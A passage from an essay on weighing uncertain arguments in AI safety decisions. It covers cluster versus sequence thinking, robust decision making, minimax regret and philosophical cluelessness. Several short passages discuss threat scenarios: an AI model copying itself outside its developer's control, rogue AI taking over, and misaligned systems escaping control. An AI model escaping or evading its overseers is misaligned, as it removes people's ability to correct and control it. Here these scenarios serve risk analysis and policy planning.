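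Few people are trying to settle these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk has done some of the research on correlated choices, but its *Overview* of that research says the subject is not currently one of the centre's priorities.

### Four ways to weigh them

The most direct approach gives such arguments *full weight*, counting each in proportion to its probability and its stakes. In the alien case, this changes less than one might expect. Suppose that publishing the invented team's method prevents catastrophes on balance, that these catastrophes would all leave space empty unless aliens filled it, and that there is a probability p that aliens would fill 90% of it at a value of 1.2. Each prevented catastrophe is then worth 1 − 1.08p, so publishing becomes harmful only if the team is more than about 93% sure that aliens would fill that space.

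Giving these arguments full weight causes trouble when the stakes are enormous. A one in a trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives has an expected value of 100 million lives, so it would rank above saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call the view that we should take such gambles *fanaticism*. Russell (2021) examines two recent arguments for this view in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* and finds neither persuasive.

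Another approach is to cap the weight of any cosmic argument, for example at a tenth of the total, but any particular cap is arbitrary.

*Discounting* means ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or shrinking them further as the stakes grow. Hanson proposed a version of the second method. In a world with N people, very few can control what happens to all the rest, so we should find a claim to that power less probable as N grows. The expected value then stays finite however large N is. Tomasik reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that someone who follows this rule might refuse to believe they could help a vast number of people, no matter how much evidence they had.

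A fixed threshold has a different flaw. If the team ignored every probability below one in 1,000, it would ignore the one in 10,000 chance that its method averts a catastrophe. A thousand similar teams would do the same, even if together they could lower the risk by 10 percentage points. The threshold also wouldn't exclude the simulation argument, since 20% is not a tiny probability.

The last approach is to *set cosmic arguments aside*. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared moral reasoning to chess. Players cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and judge the position by rough signs, such as who has more pieces. For the long-run future, Bostrom suggested judging by the probability of an acceptable outcome. But setting an argument aside gives it zero weight, which is a mistake if the argument is sound. Bostrom also noted that his rule could fail if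 some outcomes are far worse than extinction.

People who set these arguments aside can reply that they lose little. Schmied says that because we know only our own reality, things that are good here should also tend to have good effects on similar minds elsewhere, or on the people running a simulation. His one exception is that the arguments may favour somewhat more cooperation and virtue.

One of Oesterheld's own examples shows why the reply is reasonable. Survivors of a nuclear war might become less concerned about violence. If enough beings elsewhere shared their values, preventing the war would hurt those beings, so we should sabotage peace between nuclear powers. Oesterheld finds this argument implausible because it needs more assumptions, and less likely ones, than the ordinary case for peace.

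The reply is weaker when a gain here comes at someone else's expense. If our descendants settle a galaxy that aliens would have used better, the settlement is good for us but bad overall. The reply also can't be used to decide how to divide effort between the near term and the far future, since both kinds of help are good here.

The team can act on Schmied's exception with few resources by testing whether models trained to be obedient become less willing to compromise with people or AI systems that have other goals. The results would be useful even if there are no aliens, because the models will often deal with people other than their owners.

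## Combining arguments that point in opposite directions

The team now has arguments for and against publishing its training method, and the evidence behind them varies widely. The estimate of the method's benefit comes from the team's own work, the value of a month comes from an economic model, and the worry about starting a race depends on guesses about governments. The team can put everything into one calculation, or it can judge each argument separately and limit how much any one of them counts.

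Holden Karnofsky named these two approaches in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he cofounded. *Sequence thinking* means breaking a decision into a series of questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever conclusion the guesses imply. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting what each one implies, and giving the uncertain ones less influence. A perspective can be a detailed calculation, expert opinion, or a rule of thumb such as "plans like this usually go badly".

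### One chain or several perspectives

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards settling space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. She halves the vaccination estimate twice, once for overstated evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving 1/8,000 of the original. Space research still has the higher estimate if it started more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might live on other planets.

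Given the same facts, a cluster thinker counts the space estimate in that charity's favour but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour vaccination, so he chooses it.

Karnofsky calls this limit on uncertain arguments "sandboxing". An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising. An argument gets more weight only if it is more *robust*, by which he means that its conclusion is more likely to hold up after more information and thought.

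Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the team gives equal weight to five perspectives on publishing. Each yields an estimate of the net number of catastrophes that publishing would prevent in a million futures.

| Perspective | Estimate | Estimate capped at ±20 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own tests | +10 | +10 |
| Opinion of outside experts | +10 | +10 |
| Record of similar publications | +5 | +5 |
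| Rule of thumb that researchers should share findings | +8 | +8 |
| Argument that publishing would draw a government into the race | −200 | −20 |
| Average | −33.4 | +2.6 |

The plain average is negative, which counts against publishing, while the capped average is slightly positive. The answer depends on the cap, because the average turns negative once the cap exceeds 33.

### The case for a cap

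Long chains of reasoning are fragile. Karnofsky mentions Robin Hanson's ten-step argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson gave each step a probability of 50–80%. At 65% per step, the whole argument has about a 1.3% chance of being true. If the correct probability for one step is actually one in 100,000, that chance is 65,000 times lower. The −200 estimate similarly requires that a government hears about the method, believes it works, finds the money to join the race, and would otherwise have stayed out.

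Karnofsky also argues that good forecasting systems combine several models and prevent any one from dominating. If one component gives a result 10 billion times as large as the others, the most likely explanation is a coding error. Finally, he draws a comparison with a drunk person who has thought of a clever reason to jump from a height. That person should distrust the whole argument, because they would be using the same impaired judgement to correct it.

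### The case against a cap

Capping the weight of each argument can give too little weight to the one that should decide the matter. In the comments on GiveWell's essay, Nick Beckstead, a former employee, imagined someone who can see that an action might cause a nuclear meltdown, but for whom refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy. No number of objections like these should outweigh the risk of a meltdown.

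Rob Wiblin made a more general objection to cluster thinking. Suppose a cluster thinker believes that the solar system is the whole universe, and gives a charity that promotes space settlement the top mark for potential impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times as large as anyone thought. The charity already has the top mark, so its ranking does not change. Wiblin concluded that cluster thinking probably fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails when the stakes are highest.

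Karnofsky replied that keeping the ranking could be reasonable. He added that the limit on an argument should depend on how certain it is. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if it implies that something is very important, while an extremely uncertain one can matter only a little. This deals with the meltdown if the danger is reasonably clear, but the team still has to decide how certain the −200 argument is.

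One way to do this is to estimate the chance that the argument is sound. If the argument counts as −200 when sound and 0 when mistaken, the average of the five perspectives is negative when the chance that it is sound is above 16.5%. The team can investigate this chance more easily than the right size for a cap, because it can ask officials whether they would fund a new project because of such a paper.

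The team should also check whether the five numbers estimate the same thing. Averaging makes sense if each one estimates the total effect. But if +10 is the benefit of safer models and −200 is the harm from a new competitor, these are separate effects of the same action, and the team should add them. The benefit does not make the harm less likely, so the team should not cap the harm just because it is larger.

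Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, pointed out that when two confident models give radically different answers, one is badly wrong and the truth is probably not halfway between them. It is therefore better to re-examine their assumptions than to average them. He also warned against counting slight variations of a model as separate perspectives. If the team splits the −200 argument into two nearly identical versions, the capped average falls from +2.6 to −1.2, although the team has learned almost nothing new.

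Cluster thinking can also make rationalisation easier. Beckstead worried that if he had ten arguments for a view, he could dismiss the refutation of any one by pointing to the other nine. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes rationalisation for sound cluster thinking, and vice versa. The team could guard against this by writing down its perspectives and their weights before it works out the result.

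Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to explore and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make most final choices. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces unconventional ideas and makes assumptions easy to criticise. He at first resisted several ideas, including some concerns about global catastrophes, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. People had researched these ideas more thoroughly than he realised, and he later considered them extremely important.

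### Robust decision making

Both approaches produce one overall judgement about each option. *Robust decision making* is instead a way of finding out when each option would fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) recommend it for *deep uncertainty*, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are.

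It has four steps:

1. *Propose options.* The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. *Run the options through many scenarios.* A computer works out how well each option meets the goals in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. *Find where each option fails.* Analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. *Revise.* They change the options to cope with those conditions, then test them again.

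*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal, compares this to preparing for a game of Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent makes an unlikely one. The player could instead test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, on billions of simulated games. If the strategy does badly in the endgame, the player can prepare a different one for that stage.

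Robust decision making can also help people who disagree about the future agree on what to do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that planning from a single forecast leads either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, because the plan fails when the forecast is wrong. Robust decision making avoids gridlock if one option does well under everyone's assumptions.

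### Planning for a drier Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation has used this kind of analysis to plan how to run the Colorado River's reservoirs after 2026. It tested each operating plan on 400 possible sequences of river flow, which its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes. It did not assign the sequences probabilities because scientists disagree on how to estimate them.

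The sequences came from five sources:

- 36 reuse flows from 1988 to 2023, a period 11% drier than the full record since 1906.
- 64 come from global climate models.
- 100 combine a long drying trend with larger swings between wet and dry years.
- 50 rearrange the flows of a sixteenth-century drought.
- 150 combine climate projections with patterns of wet and dry years from before modern records.

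For the last two groups, an algorithm picked sequences as different as possible from those already chosen, to cover conditions that the others missed. Average flow across the 400 sequences ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, compared with an average of 14.6 million since 1906. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The agency needed both extremes because low flows can leave Lake Mead with too little water for normal deliveries, and high flows can force operators to use the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam.

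The Bureau of Reclamation's draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), reports that there are several ways to find a balance if conditions improve, but that in critically dry futures even large, unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the amount of stored water. Testing more scenarios therefore does not guarantee finding an option that works in all of them, but it can show which conditions need another kind of answer.

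The share of scenarios in which a plan fails depends on which scenarios are included, so it is not the plan's probability of failure. A plan that fails in 30% of the agency's 400 sequences could have a much higher or lower chance of failing in reality. About half of those sequences are drier than the average since 1988, partly because of the sources the agency chose. Agency staff also removed 996 unusually wet sequences from a source that contained 5,600, because they considered such high flows dubious.

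The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) reports that the agency worked with people throughout the river basin for two and a half years to choose the options. The analysis for the statement also tested each plan on 400 sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software the agency uses.

### Attempts to use it for AI policy

AI policy does not yet seem to have a comparable analysis. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reported no known use of such modelling for AI governance, and proposed building a model that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios. These might include a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the destruction of its chip factories, or a change of government in Washington.

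The proposal also lists ways the model could do harm. If several think tanks planned with the same model, they might all make the same mistakes. AI companies could use a public copy to predict what safety groups would do and reach officials first. Using several models would reduce the first risk, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) treats a variety of models as central to this kind of planning.

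Mengesha recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies but does not test any policies on simulated futures. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, such as an AI model that copies itself outside its developer's control but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

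A company could file an impressive plan and ignore it in an emergency. Mengesha suggests that participants post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Something like this seems necessary, given that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Other work uses parts of the method. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) used expert consultation to develop five scenarios for policymakers. According to the Centre for Future Generations' online version, the scenarios vary in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and in how concentrated AI development is. One of its lessons is that models anyone can download prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change.

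A full analysis would be harder for AI safety interventions than for a river. The Bureau of Reclamation had more than a century of flow records and a good understanding of how water moves through reservoirs. Nobody has similar records of how AI developers respond to safety measures, so a thousand AI scenarios could all contain the same mistaken assumption.

### Four scenarios for the team

The hypothetical team can still use a small version of the method. It keeps its earlier estimates of a 0.01-month speed-up and, before accounting for extra risk-taking, 100 averted catastrophes, but it is unsure about two other numbers. A month may be worth 0.3 or 1.2 percentage points, and extra risk-taking may cancel 10% or 60% of the benefit, which gives four scenarios.

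Private sharing has half the benefit of publishing and causes a fifth of the acceleration. If a month of acceleration adds 0.3 points of risk and developers cancel 10% of the benefit, publishing prevents 90 catastrophes and causes 30, a net reduction of 60. Private sharing prevents 45 and causes 6, a net reduction of 39.

The table shows the net number of catastrophes prevented in a million futures.

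| Option | 0.3 points, 10% lost | 0.3 points, 60% lost | 1.2 points, 10% lost | 1.2 points, 60% lost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | +60 | +10 | −30 | −80 | 80 |
| Share privately | +39 | +14 | +21 | −4 | 21 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The *regret* of an option in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result available in that scenario. In the first scenario, publishing is best, so private sharing has a regret of 60 − 39 = 21 and doing nothing has a regret of 60. In the last scenario, doing nothing is best, so publishing has a regret of 80. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is private sharing.

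Other rules can give different answers. If the team chose the option with the best worst case, it would do nothing, because in the last scenario private sharing causes four more catastrophes than it prevents. If the team treated the four scenarios as equally likely, it would again choose private sharing, which averages +17.5 compared with −10 for publishing.

Minimax regret requires no probabilities, which is useful if the team has none it trusts but ignores useful information if the team knows that one scenario is much more likely than the rest. Assuming the other three scenarios are equally likely, publishing has a higher expected value than private sharing only if the team is more than about 68% sure of the first scenario. The team can discuss whether it is that confident without agreeing on an exact probability.

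The result also depends on which scenarios the team includes. If the higher value of a month were below about 0.51 points instead of 1.2, publishing would have the smallest maximum regret. Private sharing would still have the smallest if the value were 2.1 points, Gan's figure for racing companies.

The next step is to look for where the chosen option fails. When a month is worth 1.2 points, private sharing does net harm if extra risk-taking cancels more than 52% of the benefit. To limit this risk-taking, the team could share the method only with developers who promise not to use their models in new settings until outsiders have tested it. Suppose some developers refuse, which cuts the benefit of private sharing by a fifth, but extra risk-taking by those who accept never cancels more than 30% of what remains. If the speed-up is the same as before, the net effects in the four scenarios are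 +30, +22, +12 and +4.

Sharing with these conditions does good in every scenario. But its largest regret is 30, because it gives up more of the benefit when circumstances are favourable. Minimax regret therefore still favours sharing without conditions. If the team cares more about avoiding harm than about missing a benefit, it has a good reason to add the conditions.

### A benefit missing from the table

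The table leaves out any effect of publishing on policy. A public method might give lawmakers a standard that they could require every developer to meet, which a private one could not do. Suppose this prevents x more catastrophes in each scenario. The largest regret of publishing falls to 80 − x, and that of private sharing rises to 21 + x. They are equal when

80 − x = 21 + x

so x is 29.5. If the omitted benefit is above about +29.5, publishing becomes the better choice under minimax regret. At +30, for example, the largest regrets are 50 for publishing and 51 for private sharing.

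Adding more values for the month or for risk compensation would not have revealed this benefit, because the model used for every column omitted it. Private sharing may also have side effects that the team missed, such as helping large developers stay ahead of smaller ones. Doing nothing would be the minimax regret choice only if that harm exceeded 39 catastrophes per million futures in every scenario.

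Cluster thinking can help the team notice such gaps. If experienced policy advisers all recommend publishing but the table favours private sharing, the team should follow Cotton-Barratt's advice and find out why the advisers reached a different conclusion. They may be thinking of an effect on legislation, and the team can then ask whether that effect could plausibly be worth 29.5 catastrophes per million futures. Neither method lets the team estimate outcomes that nobody has thought of.

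## When the balance cannot be settled: the cluelessness problem

Outcomes that nobody has thought of may matter more than every outcome in the team's table. The team could then do its sums correctly and still have no grounds for choosing one option over another. *Cluelessness* means having no justified view on which of two actions has better total consequences. It is a problem for anyone who judges an action by everything it causes, however distant the people it affects.

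### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman described the problem in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). In his example, a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that ordinary actions constantly have hidden effects like this, because small changes in timing alter which children are born, and those children alter other lives. The effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and we can infer very little about the total from them. He counted this against *consequentialism*, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong.

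Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that we can ignore many hidden effects. Helping a stranger across the road could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could walking past, and we have no more reason to expect it from one than from the other. In such cases of *simple cluelessness*, the hidden effects cancel out in expectation, so we can decide by the effects we foresee.

Greaves took *complex cluelessness* more seriously. It occurs between two actions, A and B, when three conditions hold:

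1. We have some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable effects would tend systematically to be much better than B's.
2. We have other reasons to think that B's would tend systematically to be much better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Bed nets, for example, save children from malaria, which may change how many people live in a country decades later. A larger population might produce more inventions or put more strain on natural resources, and there are serious arguments for both. AI safety work often meets the three conditions too. The deliberation ladder about obedient models lists reasons for and against the same research, with no agreed way to weigh them.

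### Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

Someone who cannot weigh the reasons may be unable to settle on one probability. *Imprecise credences* represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, for example every value from 40% to 60%. The range means that the person has no good reason to pick one number over the others, not that more thought would reveal the right one.

Under the *maximality rule*, a person prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Suppose a new law has between a 40% and a 60% chance of working, and the alternative is to do nothing:

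- If the law saves 100 lives when it works and costs 50 when it fails, its expected effect is between +10 and +40 lives, so passing it is better.
- If it costs 100 lives when it fails, its expected effect is between −20 and +20 lives, so neither option is better.

In the second case the options are *incomparable*, not equally good. If they were equally good, one extra life saved would make the law the better choice. Here one extra life only shifts the range to between −19 and +21, and still neither option is better.

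In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen applies this rule to the priorities of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. He compares a charity that distributes bed nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Because the indirect effects of both are so hard to assess, the rule may not favour the bed nets. He concludes in the abstract that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a long-term perspective without understating our uncertainty.

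### DiGiovanni's three premises

Mogensen's problem arises even for effects that people have thought of. *Unawareness*, the inability to list the outcomes that matter or to describe them in enough detail, makes it worse. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) builds a three-premise argument on unawareness. The premises concern only *impartial* reasons, which come from comparing an action's consequences for everyone, everywhere.

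1. *Normative premise.* To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that A looks good by a rule of thumb.
2. *Conceptual premise.* If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no argument for expecting that calculation to favour A, to favour B or to come out even. We should then neither assign precise expected values nor force ourselves to make a best guess.
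3. *Empirical premise.* Our understanding of any two actions' total consequences is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni replied to a reader that this is probably true of every pair of actions now, but that far more evidence and better theories might change it for some pairs.

A description is "coarse" here if it covers futures of very different value. In DiGiovanni's example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one where it leaves humans 1% of the space. We might give the paperclip future a weight of 80% or 20%, with no good reason for either. If the paperclip future is worth, say, 0 and the other is worth 1, the expected value of a takeover could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

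Dividing futures into finer categories helps only to a limited extent, because even the 1,024 categories created by ten yes-or-no questions each contain both good and bad futures. Campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, for example, might prevent cruelty to them and encourage them to cooperate with people, or it might help misaligned systems win sympathy and escape control. A campaigner who knows that AI sentience is hard to detect, or that most people want strict control over AI, still can't tell from this which effect is larger.

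### What the model of AI control shows

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with his model of AI control. Two of his examples differ only in the value of a future shaped by relatively benevolent humans. The table shows what each type of future contributes to the total.

| Whose values become permanent | Change in probability | Value of that future | Effect if benevolent future is worth 2.0 | Effect if it is worth 0.2 |
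|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Any other outcome | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

If a person's set includes both values of the benevolent future, the maximality rule gives no preference between doing the control work and not doing it. The work fails only on outcome robustness, since it makes a rogue future less likely under either value.

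The model cannot show that both values belong in the set. DiGiovanni invented the inputs to illustrate his view that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But someone who does have such grounds may reach a verdict on control work. With the other numbers fixed, control work is good whenever the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42. With the same changes in probability, it is good whenever that future is worth more than about twice as much as the rogue one.

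The model also lets these two values vary independently, which may exaggerate the range of results. If all advanced minds tended to reach similar values after reflection, both futures would be good, and an excellent AI future alongside a poor human one would be implausible.

In a 2021 paper that DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and MacAskill think the uncertainty is less severe. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they greatly understate how such work could backfire. Both sides could accept the maximality rule and still disagree, because their sets include different probabilities.

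In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, someone asked DiGiovanni how to decide what the set should include. He suggested starting as if choosing one precise probability, then including all the alternatives whenever choosing among them seems arbitrary. He did not claim this is a complete standard, and said that people who use precise probabilities lack one too. His method leaves much to judgement, so two careful people with the same evidence could disagree about whether they are clueless.

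### Whether unknown effects cancel out

The simplest reply extends Greaves's point about simple cluelessness. If we don't know whether the effects we are unaware of are good or bad, perhaps we should expect them to cancel out and decide based on the effects we are aware of. MacAskill takes this view of effects such as changes in who is born.

An example from the philosopher James Joyce shows when this works. An urn holds coins with one grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability x, another lands grey with probability 1 − x. Someone who draws a coin at random should be 50% confident that it will land grey. DiGiovanni agrees, because we know the coins come in matching pairs, but he thinks we know nothing comparable about undiscovered effects.

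We may even have reasons to expect an imbalance. People who like taking action may think more readily of arguments for it, and people who fear blame of what could go wrong. The hypotheses we have are therefore a biased sample of the ones that matter, and we cannot tell the direction of the bias. A campaigner who discovers a new danger also has to decide whether the undiscovered effects are likely to be bad.

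A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary found this encouraging, because if discoveries carry information about the bias, we can correct for it and act on the improved estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and does not determine an overall correction.

His reply makes exact cancellation hard to defend, but the empirical premise also requires the possible imbalance to be large enough to reverse the comparison. If undiscovered effects could add or remove only five catastrophes per million futures, they would not reverse the comparison for an intervention that is otherwise sure to prevent 50.

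### Best guesses and precise probabilities

Karnofsky's estimate that safety projects have a "50+ε%" chance of doing good implies that a slight advantage is enough to act on. One critic, Lewis, defends a similar idea by pointing to forecasters who do better than chance on hard political questions. If their guesses carry some information, ours about the long-run future may too, and weak information is better than none.

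DiGiovanni accepts that the forecasting record is some evidence for trusting such guesses. But he thinks that there is also evidence against trusting them, including the biases that affect which hypotheses occur to us, and that nobody knows how to weigh the two. If someone answers that their intuition about this weighing is also better than chance, the same doubt applies to that intuition. By this reasoning, Karnofsky is not justified in claiming the ε.

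Lewis and another critic, Shulman, also argue that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni objects that a method's average performance depends on which decisions one includes and how one weights them. Forecasting contests can compare precise and imprecise methods on questions that resolve within a few years, but they can't score claims about the next billion years. He suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often major surprises have occurred, to see which methods still perform well as surprises become more frequent.

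Richard Ngo worries that DiGiovanni's argument proves too much, because people lack precise models of the consequences of even everyday choices but are presumably not clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness begins only when a comparison depends on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. Everyday choices usually don't depend on these, because we understand the things involved and have often succeeded in similar situations. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler accepts much of the argument but points out that it is unclear where cluelessness begins. Buhler rejects only the most radical version, and holds that people can be justified in at least some contrived cases.

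DiGiovanni argues that people who try to improve the long-run future keep discovering considerations that reverse their plans. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that people in the Middle Ages with the same aim might have spread Christianity by force, without realising how much science would matter.

A participant in *AMA* found the modern examples weaker. DiGiovanni had cited early warnings about AI, which may have helped to start AI companies, but Bostrom had already named attention hazards in 2011. The participant therefore thought people had misjudged a known risk rather than been unaware of it. He also thought recent discussions mostly refine ideas that effective altruists already had in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about the risk only vaguely and had missed the specific ways it could arise.

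If the participant is right that reversals have become rarer, we have less reason to expect another. But ten years is a short record for judging plans meant to work over thousands or millions of years. Another participant mentioned gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while looking for a way to live forever.

### Forced choices, money pumps and rules of thumb

Some critics say that no two actions can be incomparable, because we have to choose one. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not give us an impartial reason for our choice. A person with two unopened letters and time to read only one has to pick one, but still does not know which is more important.

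Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends a more technical objection, that people who treat options as incomparable can lose money for nothing through a series of trades called a *money pump*. Suppose a woman finds A and B incomparable, and prefers A with a dollar to A alone. She starts with A and the dollar. She swaps both for B, which is not worse, and then swaps B for A alone, which is not worse than B, so she ends up with A but without the dollar.

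She could avoid the loss by remembering what she started with and refusing the second trade. The money pump argument rules this out with the assumption that her choice should depend only on the options still open to her. DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is far less plausible than his normative premise. He adds that even a sound argument against incomparability would not show whether A or B has better consequences.

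*Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, a 2020 paper by David Thorstad and Mogensen, proposes relying on rules of thumb instead of calculating expected values, as people do with many problems too complex to calculate. DiGiovanni answers that a rule gives an impartial reason to act only if following it tends to produce better total consequences. A rule such as "prevent disasters" has a good record over decades, but nobody has observed its record over the whole future. The rule may still be sensible to follow for reasons other than its total consequences.

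### The 2026 competition

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of the argument. EA Forum's *CFP* invited entrants to challenge one of the argument's premises, among other approaches, and Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that 76 essays were submitted. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a special prize of up to $50,000.

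The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, who credits Clifton with key points in his argument. Their verdict shows that the entries did not persuade people who had helped develop the case for cluelessness, but it is weaker evidence of what a neutral panel would have decided.

Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that some choices remain unjustified even with imprecise credences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being true. Option A is worth 100 if the claim is true, option B is worth 100 if it is false, and option C is worth 40 either way. Whatever the probability, either A or B is worth at least 50, so C is never the best option. But the maximality rule does not rule out C, because A and B are each worth only 10 at one end of the range. A coin flip between A and B is worth 50 at every probability, so it is always better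 than C.

Thornley concludes that we should avoid options that are never best and choose one that is uniquely best under some probability in the set. To find the options to avoid, he compares an action with slight variations on it. For instance, it is hard to imagine evidence that would make a $5 donation better than both $4.99 and $5.01. However, showing that $5 is not better than both does not show that it is worse than one of them.

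Clifton called the argument neat but thought that being best under one probability is very thin support for an action, since the same action may be terrible under another. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one probability, while leaving and campaigning for a pause might be better under another. He doubted that such support should override other moral reasons.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, criticizes the maximality rule. Under that rule, if an action is better under every probability function in the set but one, the single exception removes the preference. Yet the edge of the set is vague, so whether the exception belongs in it may be arbitrary. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected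 value by half the combined width of the ranges. An action whose range runs from −10 to 90 scores 40/50, or 0.8, against doing nothing, which is valued at 0.

Clifton objected that adding the same background effects to both actions can reverse the result. Vinding's essay drew a discussion in which he worked through such a case himself:

| | Expected value under four probabilities | Range |
|---|---|---|
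| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background effects | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

A has the higher midpoint at first, but B has the higher midpoint once the background is included, even though the difference between the two actions under each probability stays the same. Vinding thought this might be acceptable for a rule that judges total outcomes, and he considered the flaws of maximality worse. He also conceded that degrees of preference can be vague. In AI safety, nobody knows the ends of the ranges, so their midpoints may be just as hard to estimate.

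### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

People often respond to cluelessness by acting on the effects they can judge and ignoring the rest. "Bracketing Cluelessness" (Kollin et al., 2025) develops this idea, which it calls *bracketing*. For example, a donor could favour bed nets because they clearly help children now, and leave out their effects on distant generations.

Whether an intervention looks beneficial can depend on how we group its effects before setting any aside. Suppose a treatment gives one of two patients 10 units of benefit and takes 1 unit from the other, and each patient's chance of being the one who gains could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Each patient's expected result is then between −0.45 and +9.45, so we are clueless about the effect on each, although together they certainly gain 9. Suppose also that a third patient loses 2 units. If we set aside the effects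 on the first two patients separately, only the third patient's loss remains and the treatment looks harmful, but if we group the two together, the treatment has a net benefit of 7 units.

In *top-down bracketing*, we look for the largest group whose total we can judge. Here that group is all three patients, who gain 7 in total, so we should give the treatment. In *bottom-up bracketing*, we consider each person separately and ignore those about whom we are clueless. Only the third patient's loss then counts, so we should withhold the treatment.

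An entrant called Impartial Partially shared second prize for defending the bottom-up version. The essay argues that our reasons to help come from particular people and not from a total, so nobody should lose out merely because the total is positive. The example shows a drawback of that view, which requires giving up a guaranteed gain of 9 to avoid a loss of 2.

Aldred and Tremlett report that Mogensen was unsure whether the essay's method picks out people correctly. We can invent a name for whoever would have a certain level of welfare under one option, and the other option may then be certain to be worse for that person. DiGiovanni found the essay's approach partly persuasive, but doubted that any well-founded version of bracketing would guide action. Even bed nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others. In his own writing, he also objects that the choice of groups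 seems arbitrary, because one could sort effects by person, place or moment.

### What can still guide action

If DiGiovanni's argument is sound, it removes only impartial reasons for acting. A person can still care about honesty, compassion, promises and the people around them. *A case for ignoring unawareness* considers whether we should assume the argument is wrong, on the grounds that we would otherwise have no good reason to do anything. That assumption is less tempting because someone who is clueless about total consequences still has these other reasons to act.

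Someone might also do AI safety work to protect people over the next few decades, as Wiblin did when he put the odds of success at 60 to 40. This aim is defensible, but a shorter period does not guarantee that we can judge the effects. DiGiovanni thinks our influence on events such as an AI takeover is hard to predict even if they are only a few years away.

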